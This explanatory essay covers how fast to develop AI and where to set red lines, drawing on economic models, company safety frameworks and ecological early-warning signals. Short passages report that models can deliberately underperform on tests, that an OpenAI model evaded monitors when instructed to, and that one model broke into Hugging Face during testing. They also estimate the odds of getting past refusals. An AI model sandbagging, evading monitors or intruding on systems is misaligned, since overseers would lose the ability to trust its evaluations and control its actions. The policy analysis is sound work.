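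These figures are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two technologies start out equally good, which explains part of the initial wait. They got the 20 percent by doubling the median answer in a survey about existential risk. They say they made learning independent of adoption mostly for simplicity, and that in practice early adoption might increase the danger or help people learn about it.

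### Information that comes with use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changes that assumption and gets a very different answer. A planner chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the extent of its use, from zero if it isn't used at all to one if it is used everywhere.

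For an invented example, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and does damage of 3 if it is harmful. The second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. A planner who thinks there is a 35 percent chance of harm expects to lose 0.05 per period, and should not use AI if there is nothing to learn. But if people can stop using it once it proves harmful, using it everywhere in the first period is worth

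−0.05 + 0.9 × 0.65 × 1 = 0.535

because there is a 65 percent chance that it proves harmless and they can go on using it.

Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which tests can reveal harm before anyone adopts the technology. The table shows how much use is best in the first period, assuming lab tests have a 50 percent chance of finding any harm.

| How the planner learns | 30% chance of harm | 35% chance of harm |
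|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | none |
| From use, and people can stop | 100% | 100% |
| From use, and people can't stop | 59% | 46% |
| From lab tests, and people can stop | 100% | none |
| From lab tests, and people can't stop | none | none |

When people can't stop using AI once they start, the chance to learn from use leads optimists to hold some use back in case the news is bad, and leads pessimists to try AI on a limited scale to find out whether it is worth adopting more widely. Lab tests give neither group a reason to start early.

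Lab tests can also miss harms that depend on how large numbers of people respond. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless in the short term but has broader effects on behaviour once many people use it. Real use may be the only way to discover harms like these.

### When the first bad news is the catastrophe

Bad news is valuable in Gans's model because people can act on it. In the example, if AI is harmful, people lose a net 2 from one period of use. By stopping, they avoid losing another 2 in the next period, or 1.8 after discounting.

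Now suppose the same total loss of 3.8 comes all at once in the first period, and nobody can reverse it. Using AI everywhere is worth

0.65 × 1.9 − 0.35 × 3.8 = −0.095

where 1.9 is the value of two harmless periods. This is exactly what two periods of full use would be worth if the harm came gradually and nobody could learn anything. The planner finds out that AI is harmful, but too late for the discovery to help, so the argument for trying it disappears.

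A developer who raises the level without a catastrophe can still stay there and enjoy the benefit, but the farmers' stopping rule already accounts for this. Limited use also protects people less from a catastrophe than from ordinary harm. If 1 percent of schools try an AI tutor that turns out to be bad for children, the other 99 percent are unharmed. If one laboratory loses control of a model that can do permanent damage worldwide, the damage can reach everyone even if no other laboratory has built such a model.

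Gans mainly considers job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and notes that earlier technologies raised similar worries. The case for learning from use is strong for such harms, but it applies to catastrophes only if smaller harms come first and people notice them in time.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In practice, people learn both from using a technology and from the passage of time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning, with a firm and a regulator. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. The firm can raise the technology's level but never lower it. Both raising the level and waiting at the same level provide information. The two can interact, for example if a side effect of a high level becomes visible only after enough time has passed.

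The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is keener to take risks, because it gets more of the benefits than society does, or bears less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns, and may not know how keen it is either. It could respond with taxes, fixed caps or more complicated rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend what they call an adaptive speed limit:

1. The regulator works out how quickly it would raise the level if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information.
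2. It forbids the firm to go above that level at any date.
3. It lets the firm do as it likes below the limit, with no tax or subsidy.
4. As new information arrives, the limit changes in the way the regulator would have changed its own plan.

They prove that this rule has the best worst-case guarantee. A rule's worst case occurs when the firm's private information and preferences make the expected result as bad as possible for society. No other rule gives a better expected result in its worst case than the speed limit does in its own.

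The proof starts with an upper limit on what any rule could guarantee. Because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can guarantee the regulator a better outcome than it could get by running the technology itself.

The proof then shows that the speed limit always does at least this well. If the firm goes right up to the limit, the outcome is the one the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stays below the limit even though it is more willing to take risks than society, society should welcome the delay. Suppose the next level would bring society a gain of 10 or a loss of 10, while the firm would gain 10 or lose only 5. The firm will go ahead if it thinks the chance of a good outcome is more than one in three, but society would want a chance of more than one in two. If the firm declines, it must think the chance is below one in three, so society would decline too.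 Most of the proof is spent showing that this also holds when the firm holds back to keep its options open.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also require the rule to be time-consistent, meaning that, whatever has happened so far, the regulator can't find a replacement that would do at least as well with every possible firm and better with some. Otherwise, a firm might speed up or stall in the hope of getting a different rule later. If there are finitely many levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that also has the best guarantee over both the firm's information and its preferences. For example, a tax that fell as the firm approached the limit would push the firm toward it even when the firm had private reasons to stop, and removing that push can improve the result for society.

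The guarantee covers what the regulator doesn't know about the firm, but it doesn't protect society if the regulator is wrong about the technology. The regulator bases the limit on its own prior and its view of the gains and losses, so two regulators with different priors could set very different limits and both have the guarantee. One who thought like the hydrologist with the uniform prior would tighten the limit as the level rose, while one with the power-law prior might relax it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to monitor and enforce them.

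They do judge one past case, a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. With hindsight, they think the call was premature, because people have since learned a great deal from stronger models, which haven't caused significant harm. That is evidence about the capability levels developers have passed, but a pause could still have been reasonable given what people knew in 2023.

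### Risk per month and risk per step

Slowing down gives people time to learn, but it also leaves them longer at each level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that faster progress can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens by reducing this time. They separate state risk from step risk. When the risks are small enough to add,

total hazard = state hazard × time spent, added up over all levels + step hazard × distance advanced

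If the total hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Suppose developers must cross a range of capability in which the state hazard is 1 percent a month and the step hazard totals 0.2.

- If they take 18 months, the total is 0.38 and the chance of catastrophe is 32 percent.
- If they take 36 months, the total is 0.56 and the chance is 43 percent.
- If there is no state hazard, the chance is 18 percent in both cases.

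Slowing down therefore doesn't reduce the step risk here, and it increases the state risk. *Strategy* (2026) reproduces a passage from the paper that describes an exception. If danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster progress makes the transition riskier. For example, if doubling the speed quadruples the step hazard per month, taking twice as long halves the total step hazard. With no state hazard, the chance of catastrophe then falls from 18 to about 10 percent.

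The case for speed also depends on reaching a safer state. If the state hazard stayed at 1 percent a month after the stretch, arriving 18 months early would not reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that progress could make the world safer because new technologies may provide protection and richer societies may spend more on safety. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero, because stagnation is not safe once a risky technology exists.

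*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers whether the danger from other new technologies, such as engineered diseases, is a reason to develop advanced AI sooner. The objection is that people would have less time to learn how to control it, which could cancel the benefit or increase the total risk.

### Proposals to pace AI

According to the think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, supports slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He would first give outside evaluators access like that of employees, then coordinate limits among democracies, and finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026)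 outlines legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists four options for regulators:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares.** Companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research.
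- **Older models for research.** Companies may use AI in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A cap on risk.** Outside assessors estimate each company's danger, and the government limits it to, say, 1 percent a month.

The AI Futures Project considers the cap on risk best if regulators can make it work. Fixed shares add most of the extra time while capability is still fairly low, though it would be more useful later. But a cap relies on the judgment of assessors, whom companies and governments may pressure. The project also admits that 1 percent a month is an enormous risk to allow. By comparison, US regulators require the chance of a catastrophic aircraft failure to be below one in a billion per flight-hour.

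### Building protection before going on

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a regulator using such rules can guarantee both that the monthly hazard stays under a ceiling and that no level of capability arrives more than a year late. The one-year limit is meant to keep a rival from catching up. Whether the regulator can guarantee both depends on how much protection safety research provides.

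In Gan's model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, which makes every later model less dangerous. If n is the size of the stock, measured by how many times it halves the danger, then

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) / 2^n

Gan applies this to the AI Futures Project scenario also used in the model of racing labs. The scenario lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. It starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

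Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers need to halve it almost six times. If they used all the lab's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, so meeting the ceiling would take at least 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

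Gan's solution is to *learn, then replay*:

1. For 12 months, the lab uses all its computing power for safety research, and capability stays the same.
2. Meanwhile, its computing power quadruples, so one eighth of the new total can do the work that half of the old total did.
3. The lab then repeats the path it would have followed at full speed, one year late. It uses one eighth of its computing power for capability research and the rest for more safety research.

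This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including everything in the first two years. If the regulator can be sure that research is as productive as Gan assumes, customers can lose only 4.1 percent under another version with the same 8 percent risk. Better evidence about safety research therefore lets the regulator keep the promise with a smaller loss to customers.

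These numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates. Besides the figures for full speed, the project supplied the year's lead over a rival and a guess that good regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treated that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve that reduction. The fall from 75 to 8 percent is therefore not independent evidence that safety research works. Gan also cites lower estimates of the danger, including surveys in which AI researchers' median answers were 5 to 10 percent.

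The plan also assumes that a lab's computing power keeps growing no matter which rule applies. A company that served no customers for 30 months might struggle to pay for that growth.

A monthly ceiling on the hazard can still allow a high cumulative risk. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. It is much lower in the simulation because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

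### When to stop and study

Safety research on a weak model may not apply to a stronger one. Gan therefore compares different start times for a 12-month pause, during which the computing power used for capability research goes to safety research instead. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent in every case.

| Safety research on the strongest model | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best time to pause | Risk with that pause |
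|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | At the start | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | At the start | 15% |
| As productive as at the start | Half | After 2 months | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | After 9 months | 27% |

In the last case, developers do best to scale up first and study later, because they learn more from stronger models and earlier lessons become less useful. Pausing at the start instead would raise the risk only slightly, to 30 percent. Waiting too long to pause can be much worse, because late in the scenario the current model is already dangerous and there is little further development left to protect. At Gan's ceiling, none of these pauses is long enough to keep the later hazard within the limit, so developers following "learn, then replay" continue extra safety research after the pause.

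Gan finds that if safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares that delay the final level by a year raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. Restricting AI research to older models raises it by 17 points, because most of the extra time comes when the models are most dangerous. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by about 5 points even though nobody learns anything, because the lab has more computing power when it resumes and gets through the dangerous levels faster. This benefit could disappear if moving faster makes each step more dangerous.

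### What slowing down buys

Under the hydrologist's uniform prior, going from 10 metres to 20 carries a pure step risk of 11 percent, whether it takes the farmers a month or a century. But if they use the extra time to build an underground barrier that keeps the sea out down to 25 metres, the same descent carries no risk. A survey of the coast could also help, by showing them where to stop. And if the harm is delayed, going slowly gives it time to appear before they go much deeper.

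| Account | What people learn or build, and how | Can they undo a mistake? | What slowing down buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Whether a disaster is coming, from time alone | Only in some sectors | Fewer sectors suffer if it strikes |
| Gans | Whether AI is harmful, from using it | Yes in one case, no in the other | Less permanent harm, but also less information |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Whether the technology is good or bad, from use and time | No | A chance to stop at a lower level |
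| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Protection, from new technology and greater wealth | No | Nothing against step risk unless speed itself adds danger; more time exposed to state risk |
| Gan | Protection, from safety research | No | Less danger from every later model |

A company that slows down alone may also lose some of this benefit if its rivals go on.

Amodei asks what developers would do with the extra time from a pause. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers have much more to study in today's models, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

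That is plausible, but Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. Without that measurement, a regulator that requires a one-year delay can't say how much risk will remain, and one that sets a ceiling on risk can't say how long the delay will last. In Gan's scenario, keeping to the ceiling by slowing down requires a 12-month delay if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

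## Where should AI red lines be set if the real threshold is unknown?

A red line for AI is a limit that a company or government chooses and announces, for example that nobody may release a model that can help a novice build a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. Whoever draws the line is betting that the real threshold lies beyond it. Farmers digging a well near the sea make the same bet when they paint a mark at 40 metres to show everyone where to stop, since the sea may come in at 35 metres, at 90 or never.

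The bet can fail if the threshold lies before the line, or if the company passes the line without noticing. The stopping rule helps with the first problem, but the second calls for a safety margin, which means acting while test results are still some way short of the line.

### Building the margin

To size the margin, a company has to ask how far its models could get beyond their latest test score before new safeguards are working:

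margin = v × (time between tests + time to build safeguards) + measurement error + hidden capability

Here v is how fast capability grows, and hidden capability is what skilled users could get out of a model but the testers did not.

Take an invented company with a red line at 200 on some capability scale. Its models gain one point a month.

| Part of the margin | Points |
|---|---|
| Progress between tests, four months apart | 4 |
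| Measurement error | 3 |
| Hidden capability | 2 |
| Progress during the six months it takes to build safeguards | 6 |
| Total | 15 |

The company should therefore start building safeguards when a model scores 185. If it waited for a score of 200, a model that just missed that score could really be at 205. The company's models could then reach 209 by the next test and 215 by the time the safeguards were ready.

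If progress doubled to two points a month, the margin would have to grow to 25 points, so a margin fixed in points becomes too small when progress speeds up. The company could cut the required margin to nine points by preparing the safeguards in advance, or by halting training while it builds them.

None of this settles whether 200 was a good place for the line. Suppose the company knows that 180 is safe and thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 180 to 280. Even if the margin works perfectly, there is a 20 percent chance that the threshold lies below the line. With no margin, the models could reach 215, and the chance that the threshold lies below their score would be 35 percent. To reduce the chance to 5 percent, the company would have to put the line at 185 and act at a score of 170, which its models have already passed.

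*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives a more formal case for keeping a distance from the threshold. It models a property of an AI system that fluctuates near a critical value, where crossing that value brings a sudden jump to enormous losses. The chance of an extreme loss is then almost the same as the chance of crossing, so people can limit that risk by keeping the fluctuations well away from the critical value.

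When people know the critical value, setting the red line farther from it greatly reduces risk. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points, widening the margin from three points to nine cuts the chance of crossing from 16 percent to about 0.1 percent. A wider margin helps much less when the critical value is unknown. For the invented company, moving the line back by six points lowers the risk by only six percentage points.

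### How large are the parts in practice?

Measurement error is hard to bound when models become too capable for their tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, then unreleased, scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score sets a lower limit on the model's ability but no upper limit. OpenAI also suspected that material from the test had leaked into training, so it built another test from 20 more recently published flaws.

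Testers can also underestimate what a model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. A model with an independent 30 percent chance of success on each try has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

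Models may also deliberately underperform on tests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could do this without the company's monitors catching it. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing the model to evade the monitors, so it isn't evidence that Astra does so unprompted. But it means a low score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* give one example of how long it takes to build safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build a system that would find ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all its outside testers combined. It finished ahead of schedule in October, after seven and a half months.

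Companies can shorten the gap between tests by monitoring their models continuously. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that check all the text a model generates during training that involves tools. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning, and estimates that the monitors use roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models they check. Continuous monitoring catches bad behaviour sooner, but it can't reveal an ability that a model hasn't used yet.

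This monitoring also works only if someone switches it on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI underestimated what one of its models could do and so was not running the monitoring when the model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. When a company chooses safeguards based on a model's estimated capability, a single underestimate can make both the test and the safeguard fail.

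### From compute buffers to written arguments

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set a numerical margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic would test its models at every fourfold increase and keep a sixfold buffer before the danger level. At worst, effective compute could grow fourfold between tests, leaving a factor of only 1.5 for everything else. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a pace Anthropic's current policy uses as an illustration, that remaining factor equals about two months of progress.

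Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024, admitting that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish a buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. In place of the buffer, it required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, along with informal estimates of what further scaling would add. It also lengthened the testing interval for improvements made after pretraining from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests.

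Anthropic thought the missing buffer posed little risk as long as capabilities rose smoothly with scale. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

### The frameworks now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, has thresholds for four kinds of danger:

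- **Known weapons.** A model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
- **New weapons.** A model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- **Sabotage.** People rely heavily on AI systems that have enough access and skill to make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
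- **Automated research.** AI can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or it plausibly accounts for a doubling of the pace of AI progress that looks set to accelerate further.

OpenAI tracks its models' capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. For each area, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two levels: "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" for models that could open new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model and during the development of a Critical one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities.

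Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as well as automated AI research and models that might resist human control. The framework comes closest to an explicit margin because the company sets an alert below each level, meant to go off before a model could reach the level between two rounds of tests.

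| Company | When it assesses models | What it does when it can't rule a threshold out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | Explains the remaining risk and why it thinks the benefits justify it; promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI | When a new or significantly changed system might reach a threshold | With Astra in August 2026, applied stricter safeguards before it was sure |
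| Google DeepMind | Regularly enough for the alert to come first | Assesses how close the model is and prepares a response |

Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that can automate AI research, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause. Its earlier policy required adequate safeguards regardless of what competitors did.

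### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic had to act on an uncertain result under that earlier policy when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but it could not clearly rule that out, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore activated stricter protections, known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and called the step precautionary and provisional.

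In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had judged that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. The result was below that limit, but the groups were small and their scores varied, so the true figure could easily have been above it.

An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if it was far enough from the threshold, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment found that no stronger ones were needed. Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough from the threshold, so it used the second option. It kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, under the older protections.

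Precaution was practical because most of the work was already done. Anthropic had published its plans for these safeguards in October 2024, seven months earlier, so it did not have to choose between holding the model back and releasing it unprotected. The new filters also covered a narrow range of requests, which limited the harm from a false alarm.

Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic changed the standard by removing sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic explains that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that a trick shared among users was a more likely cause than theft by an employee. That may be right, but outsiders would find it easier to trust a change made long before the company needed it.

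### Astra and a threshold met in advance

OpenAI had less time to prepare in 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

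OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Around the same time, after the Hugging Face breach, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was indeed Critical. It released the model two days later but restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

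OpenAI had first treated a model as High for cyberattacks in February, so its models went from one level to the next in about six months. It then took 27 days to go from "cannot rule out" to release. Slowing down added margin that its safeguards could not yet provide. Whether 27 days was enough depends on how good the new safeguards are. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once, although OpenAI has further layers of protection behind them.

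Anthropic has since declared a threshold met before any of its models had reached it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November 2026 stating that Anthropic has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

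Acting on a forecast allows for the time needed to put safeguards in place, but it makes the decision harder to check because outsiders would have to judge the forecast. Anthropic had already said in February that ruling out that a model had crossed this kind of threshold was becoming harder and more subjective. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

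### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, what safeguards they apply, and what would lead them to update the framework. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Both laws separately require developers to report incidents.

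OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice. A company that ignores its own framework can now face a fine in California. But the law lets each company decide where to set its red lines and how much margin to keep, so a cautious company may take on stricter legal duties than a reckless one.

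### Can a company move a line it has reached safely?

Suppose a company announces a line at 50, reaches it without harm and proposes a new line at 60. In the toy example with a uniform prior, where someone who stops at x keeps x, moving to 60 would be a mistake. The company has a 20 percent chance of crossing the threshold on the way, so the move is worth 0.8 × 60, or 48, which is less than the 50 it already has.

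Reaching the line safely gives the company no reason to reconsider it, because the original plan already allowed for that outcome. Under a power-law prior, going past 50 could be right, but then the company should have set the line further out from the start. If harm takes years to appear, the absence of harm so far is even weaker evidence of safety.

Other news can justify moving the line. Suppose the company is at 50 and new safeguards raise every possible threshold above 50 by ten points. The company can then go to 60 without risk, and should move the line to 60 and no further. Better tests could justify a smaller margin, and new evidence about how a disaster would happen could justify a different line altogether.

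Anthropic gave a reason of this last kind in October 2024, when it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It said it had chosen the threshold while still working out what the threats were, and had since concluded that the levels of ability it first considered did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic changed the automated-research threshold in July 2026. Under the new wording, the threshold is not crossed if AI speeds research up enormously but other sources of progress run out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later, which counts against a sceptic's reading that the company was loosening a rule it was about to break.

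The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment to adequate safeguards. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, not that the old lines were in the wrong place. The models with several actors support part of this argument, because a leader's pause can achieve little if rivals keep going. But a company can make the same argument at every future line, so a promise that depends on competitors needs some way of checking what they do.

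### Is a line arbitrary if nobody knows the threshold?

A line at 200 has no better scientific basis than one at 190 or 215. This is less of a problem for people already inside the resting interval, because they can stop where they are without knowing where the threshold is. For AI, this holds only to the extent that staying at the same level is safe.

An announced line also gives rivals something to agree on. Groups in the experiments on uncertain thresholds did far better when they knew the threshold, and announcing a line can supply some of that certainty. But those players also knew they would lose money if they fell short. A company that slightly exceeds an announced line may suffer nothing, so inspections and penalties have to replace the certain loss.

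Rivals also need to use the same red line, and at present they don't. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework counts AI self-improvement as Critical if, among other possibilities, developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Google DeepMind refers to a substantial acceleration without giving a number. Even if all three kept their word, they would act at different points. Anthropic still describes its threshold as difficult to put into practice after two revisions in 2026.

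In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, asked governments to reach an international agreement on common red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. By early December 2026 there was no sign of such an agreement.

Many of the campaign's example red lines concern what people may use AI for or what it may do, such as controlling nuclear weapons, conducting mass surveillance or copying itself without permission. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues for similar limits on what an AI system can do and what knowledge it can reach. In one of Luuk's simulations, a superintelligent agent in a purely digital setting progresses 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when ten of the 100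 steps require slow authorisation. The simulation assumes that the agent can't get around the authorisation, which is a less safe assumption for a model as good at breaking into computers as Astra.

Limits on use need much less of the margin described above, because a company can know whether it has connected a model to a weapons system without estimating a hidden capability, and an inspector can check the connection directly. Governments might therefore agree on such limits sooner than on a maximum level of capability, since they would first have to agree on how to measure capability.

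## Can precursor incidents show that a threshold is near?

In Tsur and Zemel's aquifer model, farmers get no warning before they cross the threshold. Anyone who expects a warning is adding the assumption that some visible event short of catastrophe, called a precursor, becomes more likely when the threshold is near.

For an aquifer the assumption is reasonable. Salt water and fresh water mix where they meet, so wells may taste slightly salty a few metres before the threshold. Other changes can be mistaken for warnings. Groundwater gets warmer with depth wherever the seawater lies, so farmers who find warm water learn only how deep they have gone, which they already knew, and not how close they are to the threshold. A salty taste could even mean that they crossed the threshold some time ago and the harm is only now arriving.

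### What one incident is worth

Suppose an AI developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a threshold is near, say within the next ten points on some capability scale. If it is near, the probability of a certain kind of incident in any given quarter is 0.6. If it isn't, the probability is 0.2.

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers in this position, 20 are near the threshold and 80 are not. This quarter, 12 of the 20 have an incident, as do 16 of the 80. So 12 of the 28 developers with an incident are near the threshold, or 43 percent, compared with 8 of the 72 without one, or 11 percent.

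The same sum is quicker with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if near) / (chance of the evidence if not near)

The fraction on the right, called the likelihood ratio, is 3 for an incident and 1/2 for a quiet quarter. If the developer stays at the same level and the quarters are otherwise independent, the ratios multiply.

| What happens | Chance that the threshold is near |
|---|---|
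| Nothing observed yet | 20% |
| One quarter with an incident | 43% |
| An incident, then one quiet quarter | 27% |
| An incident, then three quiet quarters | 9% |
| Two quarters with incidents | 69% |
| Four quiet quarters | 1.5% |

If incidents are equally likely whether or not the threshold is near, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a hundred of them would leave the developer's probability at 20 percent. So neither a large number of incidents nor a frightening one is enough to show that a threshold is near, without a reason to expect such incidents more often near one.

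If an incident would raise someone's estimate of the probability that a threshold is near, a quarter without incidents must lower it. In the example, the developer starts with an estimate of 20 percent. There is a 28 percent chance that an incident will raise it to 43 percent and a 72 percent chance that a quiet quarter will lower it to 11 percent, which average out to the original 20 percent.

Incidents with a shared cause are weaker evidence than the same number of independent incidents. If independent incidents occurred in four quarters, the chance that a threshold is near would rise to 95 percent. If a single faulty piece of test equipment caused all four incidents, they would provide little more evidence than one incident.

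### Slowing down before a collapse

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warning signals that don't depend on the details of a system. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) suggested that such signals may exist for a wide class of systems, from lakes to financial markets. The best-known signal is critical slowing down.

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011) explains the idea with a shallow lake. Underwater plants keep the water clear, and clear water lets the plants grow. Fertiliser washing in from farms weakens this feedback until, at some point, the plants die and the lake turns murky. Cutting the fertiliser back to just below that point doesn't clear the water again. Dakos compares the state of the lake to a ball in a valley. As the lake approaches its threshold, the valley gets shallower, and a ball nudged up the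 side rolls back more slowly.

In the simplest model, a fraction φ of each disturbance is left after one period:

next deviation = φ × present deviation + new shock

The deviations then have a variance of 1/(1 − φ²) times that of a single shock. If φ is 0.5, this is about 1.3 times, and almost nothing of a disturbance remains after ten periods. If φ is 0.9, it is 5.3 times. If φ is 0.99, it is 50 times, and 90 percent of a disturbance remains after ten periods. So a system close to such a threshold should fluctuate more widely, and each measurement should be more like the one before.

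*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports the signal in a real lake. Over three years, researchers gradually added top predators to destabilise the lake's food web, while monitoring an untouched lake next to it. The signal appeared more than a year before the change was complete, but the food web was already reorganising by then.

Collapses can also come without any slowing down. A large enough shock can throw the ball out of a valley that is still deep, and Hastings and Wysham (2010) showed that some ecological models shift abruptly with no change in these statistics beforehand. *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010) argues that whether an extinction is predictable depends on what is causing the decline. Dakos gives the example of Caribbean coral reefs, which seemed to recover from hurricane damage in 1981, as they had countless times before. Then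 a disease killed nearly all the sea urchins that kept algae in check, and the corals crashed. Judging the reefs by how well they recovered from hurricanes would have given false reassurance just before the collapse.

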